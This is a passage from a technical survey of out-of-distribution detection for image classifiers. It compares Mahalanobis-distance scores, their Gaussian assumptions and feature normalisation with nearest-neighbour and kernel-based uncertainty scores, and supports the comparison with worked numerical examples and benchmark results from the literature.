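Softmax uncertainty is at its maximum at (3, 0) and low at (0, 3), while the Mahalanobis distance ranks the two points the other way. The second feature does not affect the logits, so the softmax would give the same 0.99 at (0, 300) as at (0, 3). The Mahalanobis distance increases as a point moves away in that direction because it includes the quadratic term that cancels in the softmax.

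Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions. The derivation does not prove this, because it only runs from Gaussian classes to the softmax. Any class densities of the form

p(h | class k) = g(h) exp(wₖᵀh + cₖ)

lead to a softmax with weights wₖ, whatever the positive function g, because g(h) cancels too. The shared-covariance Gaussian is the special case in which g(h) is proportional to exp(−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h). In the example, the second feature could have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 0.5 in both classes. The softmax probabilities would be identical, but the squared distance of (0, 3) would fall from 36 to 1. The second feature could also have heavy tails or two separate peaks.

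As evidence for their assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as the softmax. But the quadratic term cancels here as well, because it adds the same amount to the distance from every class. The test therefore supports the linear part of the model but doesn't test the quadratic part, which makes the score useful for detecting novelty.

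In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) consider it implausible that all classes share the same covariance. A softmax layer takes inner products of the feature vector with its weights, so the direction of the feature vector largely determines the class. The features of each class then tend to spread out along a ray from the origin, and classes spread along rays in different directions cannot have the same covariance. In a digit classifier with only two features, the ellipses drawn from the shared covariance visibly fail to fit the classes.

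If the Gaussian model held, the score would have a strong justification. *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that when novel inputs have a constant density, thresholding the smallest distance is equivalent to the best possible test. The equivalence is exact for a single class but only approximate for several, because the density sums over all classes while the score uses only the nearest. In the example, (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have a score of 2.25, but the density at (3, 0) is about twice as high because both classes contribute. The argument also relies on Bishop's assumption that novel inputs have constant density.

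### The first results and their tuning

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tried to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. They compared their score with softmax confidence and with ODIN, an earlier detector that divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the image to raise its highest softmax probability.

| Score | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
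|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8988 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.9665 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.9392 | 45% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 0.9830 | 8% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.9837 | 9% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.9914 | 4% |

The plain distance beat softmax confidence but not ODIN, so the method's lead came from two additions. The first, input perturbation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class, then recomputes the score. This helps if distances shrink more for familiar images than for foreign ones. The second computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum.

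The size of the pixel change and the weight of each layer both need tuning. For the results in the table, Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 validation images from the same pair of datasets as the test, setting the weights by training a logistic regression to separate familiar images from foreign ones. The detector was therefore tuned on examples of the house numbers it was supposed to detect as novel.

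To address this, they also tuned the detector with adversarial images in place of foreign ones. Adversarial images are familiar images with small pixel changes designed to increase the classifier's loss. The AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.991 to 0.955, and the FPR at 95% TPR rose from 4% to 24%. The drop was much larger for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844 and the FPR rose from 8% to 58%. In both cases, the detector still did better than softmax confidence and ODIN with the same tuning.

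Kamoi and Kobayashi report a similar drop for another network trained on CIFAR-100. The full method detected small ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.974 when they tuned it on such images, and 0.719 when they did not. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) avoids combining layers, citing evidence that tuning on one foreign dataset biases a detector towards it. The plain score has no settings to tune in this way, so 0.939 is a fairer estimate than 0.991 of what the method achieved on unknown inputs.

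### Which directions reveal foreign inputs

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the plain score works if its main assumption is wrong. They split the 512-dimensional feature space of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into directions of high and low variance. A classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. One that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

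Detecting house numbers showed the opposite pattern. The distance along the first nine directions had an AUROC of 0.881, and the distance along the other 503 had an AUROC of 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 for all directions together. Those 503 directions were nearly useless for classification, but they worked well for detecting house numbers because house numbers varied more along them than CIFAR-10 images did. The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to this extra variation because it divides by the variance along each direction.

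Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the class labels and measured the distance from a single overall mean, using a single overall covariance. The AUROC was again 0.939, so class information made no difference for these two datasets. They concluded that the distance and ODIN rely on different evidence and that combining the two should help. On the small ImageNet photographs, which the detectors had not been tuned on, the class-free version had an AUROC of 0.741, and adding ODIN raised this to 0.863.

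House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) instead studied foreign images that resemble the training data, a setting known as *near-OOD*. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 differed from the familiar images mainly along the 120 directions with the most variance. Along the remaining directions, familiar and foreign images had similar distances.

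Those remaining directions add noise to the score. With 512 independent Gaussian features, a familiar input's squared distance from its class mean has an average of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. If a foreign input is five standard deviations from the mean in one direction but otherwise ordinary, that direction adds only about 25 to the total, which is within the normal variation.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

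Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting a background term. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If d₀² is the squared distance to this background Gaussian, the *relative Mahalanobis distance* is

the smallest dₖ² over all classes, minus d₀².

The background density is p₀(h), and its logarithm is −½ d₀² plus a constant. Therefore

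log p(h | class k) − log p₀(h) = −½ (dₖ² − d₀²) + a constant,

which makes the relative distance a likelihood ratio, like those used to correct generative models of images. A feature that behaves in the same way in every class has about the same variance in both Gaussians, so its contribution nearly cancels.

If the classes in the two-point example are equally common, the overall mean is (3, 0). The gap between the class means adds 9 to the variance of the first feature, so Σ₀ is diagonal with entries 13 and 1/4.

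| Features | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (0, 3) | 36 | 36.69 | −0.69 |

The point (0, 3) has the same relative distance as the class mean, because the second feature does not distinguish the classes and cancels. This cancellation is useful if the feature contains only noise, but harmful if foreign inputs stand out along it, as the house numbers did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's low-variance directions. Choosing between the two distances therefore requires an assumption about which directions will reveal foreign inputs.

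In Ren and colleagues' near-OOD tests, the relative distance did better on all three networks trained from scratch.

| Training data and foreign data | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Genomics benchmark | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

The relative distance improves AUROC over the plain distance by as much as 0.16, but over ordinary softmax confidence by at most 0.025. On the genomics benchmark, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 early in training, when the classifier's test accuracy was 82%, to 0.531 by the time accuracy reached 86%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then stabilised.

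The advantage can disappear when a network pretrained on a large dataset is fine-tuned. Ren and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer on distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. With the pretrained features unchanged, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.799. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.944 and the relative distance 0.931. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that had only added noise.

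Another approach is to adjust the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also finds that the plain distance is weak on near-OOD images, and reports that adjusting the covariance improves both the plain and relative distances.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many pretrained networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. The relative distance usually worked better than the plain one, especially for networks not fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also recomputed the score using only some of the directions in feature space. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions, others needed nearly all, and one Vision Transformer did best with mainly low-variance ones. The results of Kamoi and Kobayashi and of Ren and colleagues are compatible because the useful directions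 depend on the network as well as on the foreign data.

### Testing the Gaussian assumptions

The distance works much better on some accurate classifiers than on others. Müller and Hein tested the plain distance on two networks trained on ImageNet, using NINCO, a set of photographs that its makers cleaned of ImageNet classes. The FPR at 95% TPR was 58.2% for a SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy, but only 31.3% for a Vision Transformer with 84.5% accuracy. Müller and Hein suspected that the features of some networks violate the method's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

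Müller and Hein tested the first assumption in two ways. One test used the length of the feature vectors (their Euclidean distance from the origin). The SwinV2 network has 1,024 features, and a Gaussian in that many dimensions produces vectors of nearly constant length, like the earlier Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. They drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2's features and compared the samples' lengths with those of the real training features. The real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails.

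Their other test used quantile–quantile plots. They subtracted the class mean from each feature vector, picked a direction, scaled the values along it to a standard deviation of one, and plotted their quantiles against those of a standard Gaussian. Gaussian data would fall on a straight line. The SwinV2 features departed strongly from the line at the ends, so extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The Vision Transformer features stayed close to the line.

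The test of the second assumption compared each class's variance with the shared variance along every direction, then averaged the squared relative difference over directions and classes. The average was 0.26 for the SwinV2 network and 0.05 for the Vision Transformer. The square roots give typical differences of about 50% and 22%.

Anyone can run these checks on their own network, since they require only familiar data. Passing them doesn't prove that the model fits, because a few directions may look Gaussian while others do not, but a clear failure is evidence that it doesn't.

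### The effect of feature length

In the SwinV2 network, feature length strongly influenced the score. Inputs with longer feature vectors had larger distances, whether or not they were familiar. To confirm this, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the foreign images by a constant. Doubling the features' length reduced the FPR to zero. When they cut the length to about half, the detector accepted every foreign image, and it still did when they set all the features to zero.

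The detector accepts a vector of zeros as a familiar input if its squared distance from some class k, μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ, is below the threshold. This can happen because the vector has none of the scatter of an ordinary image, which deviates a little from its class mean in each of the 1,024 directions. On the training data, this scatter gives an average squared distance of 1,024. The Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions had the same weakness, since points too close to its centre looked more familiar than its own samples.

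This explains some failures on simple artificial images. Plain black or single-colour images tend to activate a network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of simple artificial image and counted a failure whenever the FPR was 10% or more. The plain distance failed on 5 of the 17 for a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 for SwinV2 and 14 for a Vision Transformer based on CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Rejecting short feature vectors would still miss many natural foreign photographs, whose feature vectors were often longer than those of ImageNet's own images.

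### Dividing by the length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), which have lengths 5 and 10, both become (0.6, 0.8). The method computes the class means and the covariance from these normalised vectors, and it normalises the feature vector of each new input in the same way.

Normalised features all lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. But in the networks whose features had heavy tails, normalisation brought the features closer to the straight line that a Gaussian would give in the quantile plots, and it made the class variances more alike. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the rejected ImageNet images came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 634 without normalisation, which suggests that the shared covariance had become less biased against particular classes.

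Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five sets of out-of-distribution photographs. On average, normalising lowered the FPR at 95% TPR from 42.5% to 34.9% for the plain distance and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative distance. The average was 52.7% for softmax confidence and 41.9% for ViM, the best of the other detectors. The normalised plain distance beat the unnormalised one for 41 of the 44 networks and was the best method for 30. The normalised plain distance also passed all 17 tests with artificial images for each of the three networks mentioned above.

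The table compares the variance differences with the FPR for six of the networks, all of which had a larger version of ImageNet in their pretraining data.

| Network | Variance difference before | After | FPR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
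| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

The last row is the Vision Transformer from the earlier comparison. Its training recipe, "augreg", is a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Normalising made it slightly worse, and also worsened a larger network trained with the same recipe, from 21.0% to 23.9%. Müller and Hein explain that these networks already satisfied the assumptions, because their feature lengths varied little and were unrelated to the score, so normalising had nothing to correct. This advantage depends on fine-tuning, however. The augreg2 network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in its fine-tuning, yet it had the highest FPR of the six before normalisation.

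The third exception was a ResNet-50, whose mean FPR rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalising lowered its FPR from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two datasets closest to ImageNet but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the other three. Feature length apparently helped this network recognise images very different from those in ImageNet. With the relative distance, normalising worsened the results of five networks, including three ResNets.

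Violated assumptions seem to be only part of the explanation. In the table, ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA02-B had variance differences almost as large as SwinV2-B's, yet their FPR before normalisation was as low as the augreg network's. A poor Gaussian fit is a reason to test a detector carefully, but it doesn't show that the detector will fail.

Foreign images that resemble the training data also remain hard to detect. On the two datasets closest to ImageNet, the average FPR over the 44 networks fell from 62.5% to 52.9%, so the method would still accept more than half of these images.

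Normalising also has a theoretical drawback. Along a straight line in input space, the features of a ReLU network eventually change linearly with distance, so their length keeps growing while their direction normally converges. The plain distance then grows without limit, but the normalised distance levels off, possibly below the threshold.

### Choosing how much length to keep

Normalisation is a change of coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's warning about coordinates applies to features too. Rescaling a feature by a constant leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the feature's standard deviation changes by the same factor. But a nonlinear change, such as dividing each feature vector by its length, can change how the distance ranks inputs.

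Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalization adjustable by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 they all have length one. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 16 end up with lengths 2 and 4, so the ratio between them falls from four to two.

The best β varied considerably between networks and datasets. To choose it without foreign images, Janiak and colleagues measure the number of directions in which the features of familiar images vary around a typical point, and how quickly the variance within classes falls off from the largest direction to the smallest. Across networks, detection tended to be better when the product of these two quantities was low, so they pick the β that gives the lowest product. This usually did better than fixing β at 0 or 1. The evidence is a correlation over the networks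 they tried, so the rule may not work for a new one.

*MahaVar* (2026) keeps the normalised features, but its score also takes into account how much the distances vary across classes. It reports that one class is much closer to the input than the rest, and that using the smallest distance alone discards information contained in this pattern.

### Epistemic or aleatoric?

Most authors treat the Mahalanobis distance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but at least one 2025 paper uses it for aleatoric uncertainty. The two-point example supports the majority view. At (3, 0) the two classes are equally likely, so aleatoric uncertainty is at its maximum, but the distance is not unusually large. At (0, 3) the distance is large even though one class is clearly more likely.

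Real networks may not separate the two cleanly. An ambiguous photograph may produce unusual features, and then its distance will also be large. If the photograph activates the network only weakly, the plain distance may be small, as it was for the single-colour images.

The distance is also an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it does not depend on how much data the network was trained on. Once the means and the covariance are accurate, the distance for (0, 3) would stay at 36 even with ten times as many training images from the same source. Only training images with features near that point would reduce it. A foreign image, however unfamiliar, also has a small distance if its features happen to be close to a class mean.

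## Nearest neighbours and kernel estimates in feature space

The Mahalanobis distance reduces the training set to one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix, and it can fail when this summary fits badly. Another approach stores the features of the training images and compares each new input with its nearest stored examples, which avoids assuming that the classes are Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a standard normality test to their networks' features, and it rejected a Gaussian shape for every class. That result alone doesn't prove much, because with enough images such a test rejects normality even when the departures from it are small and harmless.

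### From a distance to a density

A Parzen estimate fixes the size of a region and measures how much training data it contains. A *k-nearest-neighbour* estimate fixes the number of training points, k, and measures how large a region is needed to reach them. Let rₖ be the distance from the new input's features h to the k-th closest of n stored feature vectors. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume v r^d, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 in one dimension, π in two). The ball of radius rₖ contains k of the n points, so the density is roughly

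p(h) = k / (n v rₖ^d).

The table applies this with k = 2 to the earlier training inputs at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Input | Distance to second neighbour | Nearest-neighbour density | Parzen density, bandwidth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.022 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The two estimates rank the inputs in the same order, but at 10 they differ by a factor of about twenty trillion. The nearest-neighbour estimate isn't a proper density, because it falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite.

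The ranking is the useful part. Taking logarithms gives

log p(h) = −d log rₖ + log(k / (n v)),

and the last term is the same for every input. Ranking inputs by their distance to the k-th neighbour therefore ranks them by estimated density, with the largest distance at the lowest density. The actual values are unusable in a typical feature space. With 512 features, doubling the distance lowers the log density by 512 × 0.693, or about 355, which divides the density by 10¹⁵⁴. Even a 1% error in the distance changes the density by a factor of 163.

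The accuracy of the ranking depends on how many dimensions the features actually occupy. Sun and colleagues cite an error bound for features of length one that contains the term (k/n)^(1/(d−1)). With k = 50, n = 50,000 and d = 512, this term is 0.987, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. If the features lay on a ten-dimensional surface, the corresponding term would be 0.50. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved that the error in finding the densest part of a class similarly depends on the dimension of the surface near which the data lie, even if some noise points lie off it. Ranking inputs by distance doesn't require knowing this dimension, but the dimension must be the same everywhere, because otherwise the same distance corresponds to different densities in different places.

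### Scores that compare labels

Two of the scores use the labels of the stored examples to check the network's prediction. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, take the k nearest neighbours and give each one a weight that shrinks with distance. Their *local-density confidence* is the share of the weight that belongs to the predicted class:

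D = (sum of exp(−distance) over neighbours in the predicted class) / (sum of exp(−distance) over all k neighbours).

D lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − D can serve as an uncertainty score. Despite its name, D measures agreement more than density. If every neighbour moves away by the same amount, all the weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels and leaves D unchanged.

The *trust score* of Jiang and colleagues is a ratio of two distances:

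trust = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

A value below 1 means that the closest stored example belongs to a class the network did not predict. Before computing the distances, the method discards the fraction α of each class's training points that lie farthest from their k-th nearest neighbour within the class. This removes outliers that would otherwise make a class look closer than it is.

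Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the classes, a high trust score implies that the network agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score implies that it disagrees. They point out that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since even the best classifier makes many mistakes where classes overlap.

For each class, *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) collects the similarities between the input and its K nearest training examples, then combines these with the network's output probabilities into one score.

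### The distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun and colleagues ignore the labels and use rₖ itself as the uncertainty score. Their main addition is to first divide every feature vector by its length. On one ImageNet network, this normalisation lowered the FPR at 95% TPR by 61 percentage points.

They found that familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than foreign ones, which can put familiar images far apart. For example, two familiar vectors of length 10 at an angle of 70° are 11.5 apart. A foreign vector of length 1 at right angles to one of them is only 10.0 away from it, so it looks more familiar than the other familiar vector. Normalising all three vectors to length one changes the distances to 1.15 and 1.41, so the foreign vector is correctly farther away. Ranking normalised vectors by distance is the same as ranking them by angle.

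Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on rₖ is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is familiar. The proof uses Bayes' theorem and assumes that novel inputs have a constant density wherever familiar inputs are rare. This is essentially the assumption behind Bishop's novelty rule, so the result does not show that the threshold will detect novel inputs that concentrate near the training data.

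### Separating ambiguity from a lack of data

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, try to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the same neighbours. Their method, NUQ, starts from the *Nadaraya–Watson estimate* of the class probabilities,

P(class c | h) = (sum of K(h − hᵢ) over training points of class c) / (sum of K(h − hᵢ) over all training points),

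where K is a kernel, usually a Gaussian bump. Each training point votes for its own label, and its vote counts for less the farther away it is. The formula is Bayes' theorem with a Parzen estimate for the density of each class.

With two classes, let η be the true probability of one class at h, and let η̂ be its estimate. The best possible classifier is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), which is the aleatoric part of the error. A classifier that relies on η̂ does worse only when η and η̂ fall on opposite sides of one half, and the extra probability of error is at most 2|η̂ − η|. If η is 0.6 and η̂ is 0.45, the classifier picks the less likely class and is wrong with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The increase of 0.2 is within the bound of 0.3.

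The size of |η̂ − η| depends on how much data lies nearby. For a large training set and a suitable bandwidth, the error is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and variance

τ² = C η(1 − η) / (N p(h)),

where N is the number of training points, p(h) is the density of the features, and C is the integral of K². The average of m coin tosses has variance η(1 − η)/m, so N p(h)/C acts as the effective number of nearby training points. A Gaussian error with standard deviation τ has an average size of τ√(2/π). Putting the pieces together gives

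total uncertainty = min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) τ.

The first term represents ambiguity and the second a lack of nearby data. In practice, NUQ replaces η and p(h) with estimates and sums over only the nearest neighbours. With more than two classes, it uses one minus the largest class probability in the first term and the largest η(1 − η) across classes in the second.

The derivation assumes that only the mix of inputs changes between training and use, while the correct class probabilities for any given input stay the same. An image from a new class has no correct label among the classifier's classes, so the derivation does not support using the second term to detect such images.

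### Six neighbours, near and far

Suppose a network has two features and the training set has six points, all with a second feature of 0. The first feature is −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the four points in class A, and 1.5 and 2 for the two points in class B. The network predicts A for two new inputs, one at (0, 0) and the other at (0, 3).

The table uses all six neighbours for the local-density confidence and NUQ, and the third-nearest neighbour for Sun and colleagues' score. NUQ uses a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. The table omits filtering and normalisation to keep the scores comparable.

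| Quantity | Input at (0, 0) | Input at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Local-density confidence | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Trust score | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Distance to third neighbour | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| NUQ, probability of A | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| NUQ, aleatoric term | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| NUQ, epistemic term | 0.21 | 1.97 |

For the input at (0, 0), the nearest class A point is 0.5 away and the nearest class B point is 1.5 away, so the trust score is 1.5/0.5 = 3. The Gaussian weights exp(−distance²/2) add up to 2.98 for class A and 0.46 for class B, so NUQ gives A a probability of 2.98/3.44 = 0.87.

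Moving the input to (0, 3) multiplies every Gaussian weight by e^(−4.5), or 0.011. This factor cancels in the class probabilities, so the aleatoric term stays the same. The density falls from 0.091 to 0.0010, and the effective number of nearby points falls from 6.9 to 0.08. The value 6.9 exceeds six because the variance formula is only an approximation. The epistemic term rises to 1.97, which is too large to be a probability but still clearly indicates that the class probabilities are based on almost no data.

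The local-density confidence hardly changes. As the input moves farther in the same direction, the six distances become nearly equal, and D approaches 4/6, the share of neighbours in class A. The trust score approaches 1. This reflects the weaker evidence for A over B, but the score can't be used to distinguish a distant input from a nearby one halfway between two classes.

Suppose all six points belong to class A. The local-density confidence is then 1 for both inputs. NUQ's aleatoric term is zero, and so is its epistemic term, because η(1 − η) is zero however low the density is. NUQ would therefore assign no uncertainty to an input far from all the training data if its neighbours all had the same label. Using more neighbours makes this less likely, but anyone using NUQ as a novelty detector should check how often it happens. The distance to the third neighbour does not depend on the labels,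 so it still rises from 1.00 to 3.16.

### Results for detecting errors

Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested whether their score could separate right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another set of small photographs in ten classes) and house numbers. They compared it with the entropy of the softmax probabilities and trained each network in three ways: with ordinary training; with an added *distance loss*, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart; and with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. Each cell gives the AUROC for entropy, then for the neighbour score.

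| Dataset | Ordinary training | Distance loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.833, 0.789 | 0.837, 0.853 | 0.851, 0.843 |
| STL-10 | 0.806, 0.798 | 0.786, 0.824 | 0.816, 0.863 |
| House numbers | 0.916, 0.916 | 0.907, 0.925 | 0.918, 0.925 |

On ordinary networks, the neighbour score was no better than entropy, and on CIFAR-100 it was clearly worse. It improved with changes to training, but its best result on CIFAR-100 beat entropy's best by only 0.002. The score is therefore a weak choice for someone who cannot retrain their network.

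However, the features of a second network can help. Mandelbaum and Weinshall paired an ordinary CIFAR-100 network with one trained using the distance loss, and used the second network's features to judge the first network's predictions. This gave an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.844 for the entropy of two ordinary networks. This may be because two separately trained networks make partly different mistakes.

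Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score gave clearer gains on simpler data. They tested neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on five small benchmark datasets, and the score consistently identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy. With convolutional networks on larger image datasets, it offered little or no improvement, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

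This pattern makes sense if the neighbours and the network use the same features. A good network arranges these features so that its final layer can separate the classes, so a neighbour classifier will mostly agree with it. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that NUQ's kernel classifier and the network predicted the same class for 97.5% of CIFAR-100 images. The disagreements were mostly on images with high aleatoric uncertainty, for which the softmax output is also likely to be uncertain.

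### Results for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Ignoring the absolute distance is a larger drawback here. When Mandelbaum and Weinshall used ordinary STL-10 networks to detect house numbers, their score had an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.810 for entropy. Adversarial training raised these to 0.901 and 0.870.

Sun and colleagues tested the plain neighbour distance on a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR for five sets of images from outside CIFAR-10. LSUN, iSUN and Places contain scenes.

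| Foreign images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 59.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN | 45.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN | 54.6% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 66.5% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places | 62.5% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The neighbour distance was more consistent, but the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five datasets. The Mahalanobis distance did well on house numbers, which fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that these images stand out along low-variance directions. A Euclidean distance gives those directions no extra weight.

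On ImageNet, the choice of foreign images matters even more. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the neighbour distance had an average FPR of 54.7%, compared with 67.0% for softmax confidence and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. But its lead over the softmax came entirely from Textures, where its FPR was 10.9% against 68.0%. On the other three datasets (one of plants and animals, two of scenes), its average was 68.9%, slightly worse than the softmax's 66.6%. Textures lack the objects that ImageNet classifiers recognise, so a low FPR on them may be poor evidence that the method can detect photographs of unfamiliar objects.

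Sun and colleagues' best results also required a different kind of training, *supervised contrastive learning*, which pulls together the features of images in the same class and pushes apart those of different classes, much like the distance loss. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, the neighbour distance had an average FPR of 38.5%, against 63.2% for a Mahalanobis-based score. This comparison is fair because both scores used the same network. The paper also reports an improvement of 18 percentage points over the best baseline, but that baseline used the ordinary network, so the figure combines the effects of the score and the training.

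More recent results make the advantage over Gaussian methods less certain. In Müller and Hein's 2025 tests, normalising the features usually helped the Mahalanobis distance too. Even without normalisation, that distance gave an average FPR of 49.5% on their ResNet-50, compared with 87.4% in Sun and colleagues' test. The two papers used different sets of foreign images, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap shows that it is risky to judge either method from one network and a few datasets.

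Kotelevskii and colleagues used NUQ's epistemic term to detect out-of-distribution images. On CIFAR-100, it matched DDU, which fits a Gaussian to each class. In detecting images of house numbers, NUQ had an AUROC of 0.897 and DDU 0.896, each with a standard deviation of 0.016 across three training runs. This is unsurprising, because NUQ also estimated density with a mixture of Gaussians in this experiment. On ImageNet, it used a kernel density estimate instead.

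| Foreign images | Softmax confidence | DDU | NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions of ImageNet classes) | 0.804 | 0.801 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet-O (classes outside ImageNet) | 0.282 | 0.741 | 0.824 |

The paper's discussion swaps the two datasets when describing these results, but the assignment in its table is more plausible. ImageNet-O contains images selected because an ImageNet classifier confidently assigned them to a wrong class, which would explain a softmax AUROC far below 0.5. The nearly perfect score on ImageNet-R is not necessarily desirable, because its images show familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. A network may classify many of them correctly, and a detector that rejects nearly all of them would discard those correct answers.

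Kotelevskii and colleagues chose the density estimate that worked better in each experiment. Someone without examples of the foreign images might choose less well.

NUQ's flexibility also helped on small text datasets. With only 1% of the training data for judging whether sentences are grammatical, DDU was much worse than plain softmax confidence at deciding which predictions to reject, while NUQ was at least as good as softmax confidence.

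### What the distances assume

All four scores need distances that reflect relevant similarity, which training doesn't guarantee. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the final layer's weights by 10 leaves every logit unchanged. But in the six-point example, it would raise the local-density confidence at (0, 0) from 0.84 to 0.99998, because the nearest points would dominate the sum. Mandelbaum and Weinshall tried dividing by a typical distance but found that this made the results worse. The trust score is a ratio, so rescaling all the features doesn't affect it, and Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising. NUQ can adapt by changing its bandwidth. None of these remedies helps when one feature is badly scaled relative to another.

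The density and the class probabilities must also be roughly constant across the neighbourhood. Near a sharp boundary between two classes, a large neighbourhood includes points from both sides, so an unambiguous image will look ambiguous. Some classes also have more widely scattered features than others, so a single distance threshold will reject more images from those classes. The *local outlier factor*, an older method, addresses this by comparing an input's distances to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. However, in one of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, its FPR was 40.1%, against 11.1% for the plain distance, so the correction can make results worse.

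The stored examples also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the network. A mismatch directly affects NUQ's class probabilities. If the ratio of class B to class A is three times as high in use as in the training set, the estimate of 0.87 for class A in the example should be 0.68.

Adding examples to the stored set can also mislead. If the set includes features from enough images of a new animal, the neighbour distance for that animal will fall and the detector will accept it, even though the classifier still has no label for it. For novelty detection, the stored set should therefore contain only examples the network has learned from.

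### Choosing k and the bandwidth

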